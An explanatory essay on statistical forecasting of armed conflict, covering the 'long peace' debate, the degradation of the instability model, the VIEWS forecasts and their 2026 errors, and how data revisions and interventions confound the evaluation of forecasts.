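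Pooling countries provides more transitions but assumes that the same rules apply to all of them. In *Forecasting Change in Conflict Fatalities with Dynamic Elastic Net*, Attinà, Carammia and Iacus (2022) reject that assumption and fit a separate model for each of 35 countries, choosing from more than 700 variables. In nine countries, there was so little variation that the software used the country's past average instead. In the others, the selected variables differed between countries and over time. Attinà and colleagues take this as evidence that the causes of conflict differ in the same way. That is plausible, but with so many candidate variables and so few months of data, some of the differences in selection are probably due to chance.

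A process that switches regimes can also look like one with long memory, in which the influence of past events fades so slowly that it is still noticeable decades later. In the two-state example, the correlation between a country's state now and its state *n* years later is 0.73ⁿ, which falls to 0.04 after ten years. If both kinds of switch were ten times rarer, the correlation after ten years would still be 0.76, and a few decades of data would make it hard to tell this slow fading from long memory. Francis Diebold and Atsushi Inoue showed in 2001 that this confusion is a general problem when switches are rare and can persist even in long records.

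Long memory and regime switching imply different forecasts. Under long memory, a country gradually becomes safer as more time passes since its last war, whereas under regime switching, a peace settlement can reduce the danger at once and a new crisis can bring it back just as quickly. Either process could produce the 25-year effect of past conflict that von der Maase describes.

### Has war between states declined since 1945?

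Wars between states have killed far fewer people since 1945 than in the previous three decades. Researchers call this the "long peace" and have long debated whether it reflects a lasting change. Steven Pinker's book *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) popularized the argument that violence has declined. The dispute shows how well statistics can distinguish a lasting change from a lucky run with nearly two centuries of data.

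In *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2018) asked whether a process with unchanging rules could have produced the historical record of wars between states. The data, from the Correlates of War project, cover 95 such wars from 1823 to 2003, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. The largest is the Second World War, with 16.6 million. The simplest of three models keeps the actual starting dates and draws the size of each war at random from the 95 recorded sizes. A war is equally likely to be large whenever it starts, so any trend in size in a simulated history is due to chance.

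Clauset counts a war as large if it is in the top quarter by battle deaths, which means at least 26,625. There were 19 large wars from 1823 to 1939, or one every 6.2 years, and five from 1940 to 2003, or one every 12.8 years. In 62% of the simulated histories, there was a similarly quiet period, with five or fewer large wars in at least 64 years. The violence from 1914 to 1939 was less ordinary but not extraordinary, since 11% of the histories also had ten or more large wars within 27 years.

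The 62% refers to a quiet period anywhere in the record. Someone who had a reason to single out the years after 1939 could test that period alone. If 24 large wars fell at random over the whole 181 years, the chance that five or fewer would fall in the last 64 is about 10%. That is stronger evidence against the theory of no change, but not enough to reject it at the usual 5% level.

To find out how long the peace must last to count as a trend, Clauset extended the simulations into the future, assuming that large wars would keep occurring once every 12.8 years. The real record would need another 100 to 140 years, depending on the model, to fall below 95% of the simulated ones. Even with no large wars after 2003, the wait would be only a few decades shorter. Clauset told Nautilus, in *Why our postwar long peace is fragile*, that a model with information about who fought, where and why might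 shorten the wait.

Clauset allows that the risk of large wars may have changed, but claims that any change cannot have been dramatic. Even this may be too strong. Large wars became half as frequent after 1939, and because the test cannot distinguish this drop from chance, it cannot rule out that the underlying risk halved.

Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, reached a similar conclusion from a much longer record, covering 60 CE to 2015. They focused on conflicts with more than 50,000 deaths and used extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest observations. They also allowed for errors in historical death tolls. According to Taleb's book *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), the timing of these conflicts is memoryless, so the time since the last one does not help predict when the next will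 come. Taleb also argues there that year-to-year changes in average deaths make the risk look smaller than it is, because the average depends on disasters too rare to appear in most periods.

That is a sound warning about averages, but weaker evidence that the risk stayed the same after 1945. Those years make up less than 4% of the record, and a general test for change could easily miss a shift so near the end. Michael Spagat and Pinker objected that Cirillo and Taleb had not directly compared the periods before and after the Second World War. Spagat and Stijn van Weezel later made that comparison and, as Fagan and colleagues report, could reject the hypothesis of no change for some definitions of a large war.

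Other researchers estimated the date from the data. Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, also used 95 interstate wars from Correlates of War, but they modelled the whole distribution of battle deaths instead of only the extreme tail. They found evidence of a change, most likely in 1950, after which wars tended to be less deadly. An earlier analysis by Cunen and Hjort had put the clearest change in 1965, according to PRIO's *The Long Peace Most Likely Began during the Vietnam War*. Hjort told Apollon, the University of Oslo's research magazine, that the break could also have come in 1945 or at the end of the Vietnam War, but that the difference between the earlier and later wars was clear whatever the date.

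Fagan and colleagues applied their method to Correlates of War and to a related dataset by Kristian Gleditsch, both of which include civil wars. Across versions of the data, changes clustered around 1910 and 1950, with others in the 1830s and in 1994. The method found no change in wars between non-state groups, which is some reassurance that it doesn't find breaks everywhere. The journal version, *Change point analysis of historical battle deaths* (2020), describes the changes by broad periods, such as the "early to mid-20th century". *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) also used Gleditsch's data and found some evidence of a decline from 1947.

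### Why the answers differ

The studies disagree partly because they start from different defaults. Clauset starts from a stationary model, in which the rules don't change, and tests whether the data contradict it. Nygård and colleagues look for the most likely date of a change and estimate how uncertain that date is. Both results can be correct, because data on only 95 wars can favour a change in 1950 without being strong enough to reject the stationary model.

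The studies also measure different things. Cirillo and Taleb look at the worst disasters, so they could miss a change that made ordinary wars smaller. Fagan and colleagues order wars by starting date but ignore the time between them, so their method would find no change if wars became rarer but no smaller.

Dividing deaths by world population also makes recent wars look smaller than absolute counts do. A war that killed a million people would have killed 40 of every 100,000 people alive in 1950, but only 12.5 of every 100,000 in 2022. Clauset objects that dividing by world population treats a larger population in Canada as if it should make a war in Yemen deadlier. Pinker prefers the rate because it approximates one person's chance of dying in a war. Each measure suits a different question, but a fall in deaths per head doesn't show that states have become less likely to fight enormous wars.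 Fagan and colleagues found a change after the Second World War with both measures, although the evidence was less consistent after they adjusted the Correlates of War data for population.

The break date matters because there are so few large wars. Moving it from 1945 to just after the outbreak of the Korean War in 1950 puts one of the deadliest wars of the period before the break, which makes the later years look more peaceful. These methods also do not test Pinker's idea of a gradual decline, because they are designed to detect sudden changes. Fagan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not consider continuous change.

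Even if everyone accepted the changes around 1910 and 1950, they would not show that the later one was permanent. The world may have entered a violent regime and then left it, while the underlying rules still allow it to return. The record since 1816 contains only one such entry in about 150 calmer years, which is compatible with a true average anywhere from one entry every 27 years to one every 6,000.

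If the process that produces wars changed permanently in 1950, forecasters should give the world wars less weight, because they are a poor guide to the future. But if the world only returned to a calmer regime, the world wars are the best available evidence of what happens when that regime ends.

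## What has happened to conflict forecasts in use

The clearest measured decline is in a model of political instability, which includes both civil wars and nonviolent reversals of democracy. *A global model for forecasting political instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010) covers countries worldwide from 1955 to 2003. The model was over 80% accurate at distinguishing, two years ahead, countries that became unstable from those that stayed stable. It uses only a few variables, the most powerful of which is a five-category measure of a country's political institutions. The category that stands out is partial democracy with factionalism, in which elections matter but rival blocs refuse to compromise.

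An early-warning model with 80% accuracy can still produce mostly false alarms, because instability is rare. Suppose three of 160 countries become unstable in a year, and the model correctly classifies 80% of the countries that become unstable and 80% of those that stay stable. It will catch two or three of the onsets, but it will also warn about 31 countries that stay stable.

Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019), in *The Future is a Moving Target*, reassessed the model and found that its predictive power varied substantially over time. It peaked in 1995–2004, the period Goldstone and colleagues had used to validate the model, and was relatively poor in more recent years. The reassessment also found that the Arab uprisings of 2011, which broke out in autocracies rather than in factional partial democracies, do not alone explain the decline.

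### Changed causes or a lucky decade

Bowlsby and colleagues conclude that the causes of instability change over time, which would be concept drift. But the model's results for 1995–2004 could also have overstated how good it was, because its developers chose a version that happened to fit those years.

Suppose a team tests 20 versions of a model on a decade with 20 conflict onsets, and each version would catch 70% of onsets in the long run. If the versions succeed and fail independently, the best of them will catch about 88% in that decade. Afterwards it will drop back to 70%, even though nothing in the world has changed. Real versions share variables and tend to miss the same countries, so the actual drop would be smaller.

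The dates are consistent with this explanation. Goldstone and colleagues studied onsets up to 2003, so nine of the ten validation years fall within the period they examined while developing the model. Even if they estimated its coefficients only on earlier years, they could have known which variables predicted onsets in those nine. Drift after 2004 would explain why the model did worse in later years, but not why it also did worse before 1995, in years its developers had studied too. Perhaps the decade after the Cold War was easier to predict.

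Evidence from two other models supports the explanation that the world changed. Bowlsby and colleagues found similar problems in a model of nonviolent uprisings that Chenoweth had helped develop, and in a model of the onset and continuation of armed conflict. One team may have been lucky with its test period, but it is less likely that all three were. However, the three models rely on similar slow-changing features of countries, so they could share a weakness unrelated to drift.

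Refitting the instability model on data from after 2004 would help to separate these explanations. If the same variables then predicted as accurately as before, the relation between institutions and instability must have changed. If the refitted model did no better than the original, the 80% may never have been a fair expectation, or the later onsets may have depended on something the model leaves out.

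### VIEWS against simple benchmarks

VIEWS has a shorter record, but its team has published forecasts continuously and scored them. In *ViEWS 2020*, the developers evaluated their live forecasts from July 2018 to December 2019 and found that they did well compared with test forecasts for 2015–17. This comparison is useful because developers use such historical tests to predict how a system will perform in use. However, it covers only eighteen months of live forecasts and doesn't show how much the system improves on a simple rule.

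VIEWS's competitions include simple forecasting rules, which have done well. In the first competition, teams forecast changes in the number of deaths. Hegre and colleagues report that a model that always predicted no change beat most of the entries on common measures, and that even very sophisticated models tended to miss outbreaks of conflict in previously peaceful places.

For the 2023/24 challenge, 13 teams forecast the whole distribution of deaths instead of a single number. In late June 2024, they submitted their final forecasts for each month from July 2024 to June 2025, using data up to April 2024. The organisers scored the forecasts as records arrived. PRIO reported that by February 2025 a benchmark called Conflictology led the rankings for both countries and grid cells. For countries, Conflictology is the rule described earlier that uses the last twelve months as a forecast distribution.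 The observed Markov model by Randahl and Vegelius and a statistical model by Patrick Brandt were close behind at country level. At grid level, random forests from the University of the Bundeswehr in Munich came closest.

The result is disappointing for models with many features, but it is not evidence that they had degraded. The teams had only just submitted them, and a simple rule had also beaten most entries in the earlier competition. The period also favoured Conflictology, because much of the killing took place in wars already under way. The rule does not have this advantage in a year with a large new war, such as 2022.

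PRIO uses a more flattering measure and reports that VIEWS correctly identified six of the ten deadliest countries in 2023 and seven in 2024. These figures need a baseline too. If a quarter of the countries dropped off the list each year, copying the previous year's list would get seven or eight right.

### A new version in November 2025

VIEWS began using a new model, fatalities003, in November 2025. It published new forecasts from both this model and its predecessor, fatalities002, so that users could compare them.

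The team had also rewritten the software that produces the forecasts and redesigned part of the database behind it. PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026), a report to one of the project's funders, says the team needed the rewrite to start forecasting how many people will require aid and to improve the underlying conflict forecasts. It adds that the new software makes it easier to model uncertainty and to supply figures for an insurance scheme. These are good reasons for a rewrite whether or not the old model had drifted, so the new version is not evidence of drift.

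Comparing the two versions' accuracy will take years, because forecasts issued in November 2025 extend to late 2028. A single monthly run for 190 countries contains 6,840 country-month forecasts, but it provides far fewer independent tests because both versions are tested on the same few wars.

The switch also complicates monitoring, because differences between October's forecasts and November's combine the effects of new fighting and a new model. Running both versions on the same data separates these effects. If the new version then forecasts twice as many deaths in a country as the old one for the same month, the difference comes from the model or its software.

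### The forecasts for 2026

In December 2025, PRIO published VIEWS's central estimates of deaths in state-based conflict in 2026 for the ten countries with the highest forecasts. Our World in Data, a research website that republishes UCDP's records, has provisional counts for January to June 2026. The table compares those counts with half of each annual forecast, which is only a rough guide because deaths are rarely spread evenly over a year.

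| Country | Forecast for 2026 | Half the forecast | Recorded, January–June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palestine/Israel | 7,700 | 3,850 | 767 |
| Pakistan | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 1,552 |
| Nigeria | 1,900 | 950 | 1,556 |
| Yemen | 1,300 | 650 | 177 |
| Lebanon | No more than about 1,200 | No more than about 600 | 4,365 |

All the counts are for state-based conflict. The count for Palestine/Israel combines 13 deaths in Israel with 754 in Palestine. The Palestine figure is what remains of the relevant Middle East total after subtracting Lebanon and Israel. The count for Pakistan leaves out civilians, so the true figure is probably higher. Lebanon was not in VIEWS's top ten, so its forecast can't have been much above the 1,200 deaths forecast for Burkina Faso, which was tenth.

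Lebanon is the largest miss. In six months, UCDP recorded more than three and a half times as many deaths there as VIEWS could have forecast for the whole year. The war may have been a return to an earlier pattern of conflict, since Israel and Hezbollah had fought in Lebanon as recently as 2024. A model can allow for such a return and still give it a low probability.

Halfway through 2026, the VIEWS forecast for Palestine/Israel was five times the number of deaths recorded, but it had correctly predicted a fall from 2025. UCDP had recorded about 14,000 deaths there from January to October 2025, or 1,400 a month. PRIO says the lower forecast for 2026 partly reflects the Gaza ceasefire of October 2025. A forecast that simply repeated the 2025 monthly rate would have given 8,400 deaths for the first half of 2026, more than twice the VIEWS figure and eleven times the number recorded.

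Two of the five forecasts look too high and three too low, so the errors don't suggest that the model missed a general rise or fall in the danger of war. But Lebanon is in the table because it was a surprise, and five countries chosen this way can't show how well VIEWS did overall. A fair test would score every country, including the many where VIEWS correctly forecast almost no conflict, and compare the result with a benchmark such as Conflictology.

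A large error in one country in one year is weak evidence against a central estimate, even when it concerns the deadliest war in the world. VIEWS forecast 28,300 deaths in Ukraine. UCDP had provisionally recorded 59,600 deaths there by October 2025, a rate of about 71,500 a year. PRIO says that the model allows for the possibility that the war will end and that its forecasts tend to be conservative. If, to use invented probabilities rather than VIEWS's own, there were a 40% chance of another year at the same intensity and a 60% chance that the fighting would stop at once, the average would be 28,600 deaths. That is close to the VIEWS forecast, but the actual number would be either about 71,500 or zero.

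VIEWS's forecast of 4,300 deaths in Sudan covers only state-based conflict, for which UCDP had provisionally recorded about 7,200 deaths in 2025 by October. The forecast excludes most of the killing that followed the fall of El Fasher, because UCDP classes massacres of civilians as one-sided violence. According to Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026), those massacres were the main reason worldwide deaths from one-sided violence reached about 76,500 in 2025, the highest level since 1994. Comparing the forecast with Sudan's total death toll would show an enormous error, but much of it would arise because the total includes violence that the forecast doesn't cover.

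### When the record changes

Forecast errors can also change when the recorded outcomes are revised. UCDP's provisional figures showed about 6,000 deaths a month in Ukraine for the first ten months of 2025. Uppsala University now reports at least 94,700 deaths in the Russia–Ukraine war for the full year. If the provisional figures had been complete, there would have been about 17,500 deaths in each of November and December, almost three times the earlier monthly rate.

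The later figure also includes deaths on Russian soil, where Ukrainian troops were still fighting early in 2025, but much of the gap between the two figures is probably due to revision. A forecast of 71,500 deaths for the year would have looked almost exactly right in October but a quarter too low the following June.

According to Högbladh's *UCDP Candidate Events Dataset Codebook* (2026), UCDP extracts its provisional records on the 20th of each month, before its researchers have had time to look into every event. The records therefore include events that do not yet meet the full definition but probably will once more information arrives. A status code marks the doubtful ones. For example, "check deaths" can mean that the toll of a large attack is still unclear, and "check type of violence" can mean that some of the deaths may belong in another category. In the final records, UCDP drops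 some events and adds others.

The rules matter most for new conflicts. When a new pair of opponents first appears, researchers may not yet have checked for the dispute over government or territory that a state-based conflict requires, in which case they mark the events "check incompatibility". The 25-death rule applies only to the final data, so an apparent outbreak can also trigger an alarm one month and disappear from the record a year later.

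Small errors are easy to find in the 2026 records. Our World in Data shows one death from an attack on civilians in Bangladesh in the release for January to March, but none in the release for January to June. For Lebanon, the highest estimate of state-based deaths in the half-year is 4,065, which is impossible because it is 300 below the lowest estimate, so at least one entry needs correcting. Adding up the monthly files can also count deaths twice, because an event that began in January and ended in February, for example, appears in both months' files.

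Differences between provisional and final data can make a sound model look worse. VIEWS trains on final data but has to use provisional data for recent months. If the provisional counts are too low, the model forecasts too few deaths. Scoring that forecast against equally low provisional outcomes may hide the error until the final data come out.

Final records also depend on somebody reporting the deaths. Suppose the press used to report 80% of deaths in a war, but reports only 60% after foreign reporters leave. Recorded deaths fall by a quarter even if the fighting hasn't changed, and a long-range forecast made before the reporters left looks a third too high. Forecasts for the next month soon adjust, because the model uses recent recorded deaths as a feature. Once their errors return to normal, a detector that monitors those errors would normally raise no alarm, even though the forecasts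 are now further below the true number of deaths.

VIEWS uses ACLED's data as predictors but forecasts UCDP's counts. If ACLED improved its coverage of one country, VIEWS's inputs would show more violence there while UCDP's count stayed the same. Coding rules change too. UCDP moved from version 1.4 to version 1.5 of its provisional codebook between the first two quarterly releases of 2026. Operators have to read such a revision to learn whether it changes the rules or only clarifies the wording.

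UCDP designs its final event data to be consistent across countries and years, even if that makes the record of any one conflict less complete. This consistency makes the final data the better standard for judging a model over time. Totals based on UCDP data can still differ, however. For 2025, Uppsala University reports around 244,600 deaths from organised violence, while PRIO reports more than 255,000. A 4% gap would hardly affect a ranking of countries, but it is larger than some of the differences between competing models.

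### When people act on a warning

A forecast of war can also turn out wrong because someone acted on it. If a warning leads to mediation and the war never starts, the forecast counts as a false alarm.

Suppose a model correctly gives each of 20 countries a 30% chance of conflict, so six conflicts are expected on average. If diplomats intervene in half of the countries and cut the risk there to 15%, the expected number falls to 4.5. The model then appears to overstate the risk, although it was right about what would have happened without the diplomats. One such group is too small to reveal the effect, because four or fewer conflicts would occur by chance about 24% of the time at the original risk.

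Retraining could make the model less useful. A model refitted to many such cases would correctly estimate the average risk across countries with and without mediation, which is 22.5%. If diplomats acted only on forecasts above 25%, they would stop intervening, and the risk would go back to 30%.

Warnings could also do harm. A government warned of a rebellion might arrest opposition leaders and provoke one, which would make the forecast look more accurate than it was.

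To measure either effect, researchers need to know who acted on which forecast, and VIEWS's developers rarely do. According to PRIO, the British, German and Canadian governments use the forecasts for internal planning, but because of political sensitivities the team seldom learns how. Other organisations use the forecasts alongside other information, and the team can't tell how much the forecasts affect their decisions.

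Even a complete list of actions would not show whether they reduced conflict, because people usually act where they expect the worst. Suppose 10 of the 20 countries have a 50% risk of conflict and the other 10 have a 10% risk. The model doesn't distinguish between them and gives all 20 a 30% risk, but diplomats have better information and concentrate on the high-risk countries, where they reduce the risk to 35%. Conflict then follows in 35% of the countries that received help and 10% of those that didn't, so a simple comparison would suggest that mediation causes war, even though it reduced the risk.

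A fixed rule for acting on forecasts would make the effect easier to study. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization is working with VIEWS on a protocol that would feed the forecasts automatically into decisions about aid to prevent food crises. If the protocol released money whenever a forecast passed a threshold, researchers could compare places just above the threshold with those just below, which should otherwise be similar. They would need many places near the threshold, and they would learn only about that kind of aid, which may save lives without preventing battles.

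Forecasters can easily attribute any false alarm to successful prevention. According to WRI's *Conflict Forecast* (2024), a data page from the World Resources Institute, half of the conflict predictions from another early-warning tool are false positives. Some of those conflicts may have been prevented, but a tool with a noisy signal would produce many false alarms even if nobody read its forecasts. Prevention also can't explain why a model forecasts too few deaths, as it did for Lebanon.

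### More conflicts, and what that means for the models

Armed conflict did change in these years. UCDP recorded 65 state-based conflicts in 2025, the most in its data, which begin in 1946. Thirteen were wars, meaning they caused at least 1,000 battle-related deaths that year. Conflicts between states rose from two in 2023 to four in 2024 and eight in 2025, also a record.

If such conflicts arose independently at an average of two a year, chance would produce a year with eight or more about once in 900 years. That figure exaggerates how unlikely the increase was, because the conflicts are not independent (Israel's conflicts with Iran and Syria both count towards the eight) and because it describes only the record year. Even so, that last increase, fourfold in two years, suggests that something other than chance was involved.

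The comparison with 1946 is less reliable. There are far more states now, and so more governments that can be party to a conflict. A clash that kills 25 people is also easier to notice today than in the 1940s. Large wars were always harder to miss, and their number in 2025 was the highest since 1992, though not the highest on record.

The number of conflicts can reach a record without forecasting models becoming outdated. PRIO counts a record 65 conflicts, but in only 35 countries. If a new rebel group starts fighting in a country already at war, the number of conflicts rises by one, but a model that forecasts whether the country will pass 25 deaths in a month may need no correction. A rise in conflicts between states is a more serious concern for models trained mostly on civil wars. Even that rise would be concept drift only if countries with the same features now faced a different risk.

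Deaths from one-sided violence rose more than fivefold in 2025, while deaths in non-state conflicts fell to about 14,500, the lowest since 2013. A general rise in violence is therefore too vague to explain the errors of a model that forecasts only one of these types.

### Telling the causes apart

The easiest check is to score old forecasts again once UCDP publishes its final data. If a run of bad scores disappears, the provisional outcomes caused it. Developers can then rerun the same model with final values in place of the provisional inputs. If its forecasts improve, the provisional inputs had also made them worse. Both steps require a saved copy of every forecast and the data behind it, because later releases replace the earlier numbers. Neither step can reveal deaths missing from the final record, and both come too late to help with forecasts that people are using now.

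Running an old model alongside its replacement shows whether the change helped, but not why. If fatalities003 beat fatalities002, it could be because of fresher training data or a better design. A third model, fatalities002 refitted to recent data, would separate the two effects. Suppose the Brier scores for forecasts of whether deaths would exceed 25 in a month were 0.060 for the frozen model, 0.056 for its refitted copy and 0.050 for the new version. Fresher data would then account for 0.004 of the improvement and design for 0.006. The frozen model also has to receive its features in the old form, or the effect of a software change could be mistaken for ageing. If all three models scored the same, they might all be sound, but they might also all lack a feature that had become important.

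Comparing regions and horizons helps because each month of fighting is the target of many forecasts. By the time UCDP records the deaths for June 2026, VIEWS has forecast that month up to 36 times. Developers can arrange the errors by the date of the forecast and by the month it was for:

| Cause | Forecasts that go wrong |
|---|---|
| Broken feed or bad refit | Those issued after the fault, for any month |
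| Surprise war | Those issued before the war for months during it, mostly in one region |
| Faulty outcome records | Those for the affected months, whenever VIEWS issued them |
| Lasting change in how wars start | Those for months after the change, including forecasts issued later, in every region where it applies |

Each fault's pattern of errors is clearest when the fault is large and occurs alone. A collapse in reporting and a real lull in the fighting look the same in the data, because both lower the recorded deaths for the months affected. A surprise war can spread to neighbouring countries and resemble a wider change in the relationship between the model's inputs and conflict. Errors in long-range forecasts can't be measured until years after the forecasts are made.

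Experts can supply information that is missing from the data. Someone who follows Lebanon closely can judge whether a death toll is credible, and someone who worked in a foreign ministry may know whether a warning led to talks. Hindsight can bias their judgements, because a war can seem inevitable once it has started. Developers can reduce this bias by asking for written judgements before the outcome is known, and by including cases in which the model did well without saying which they are. Even when experts agree that a ceasefire held because of mediation, they are still guessing what would have happened without it.
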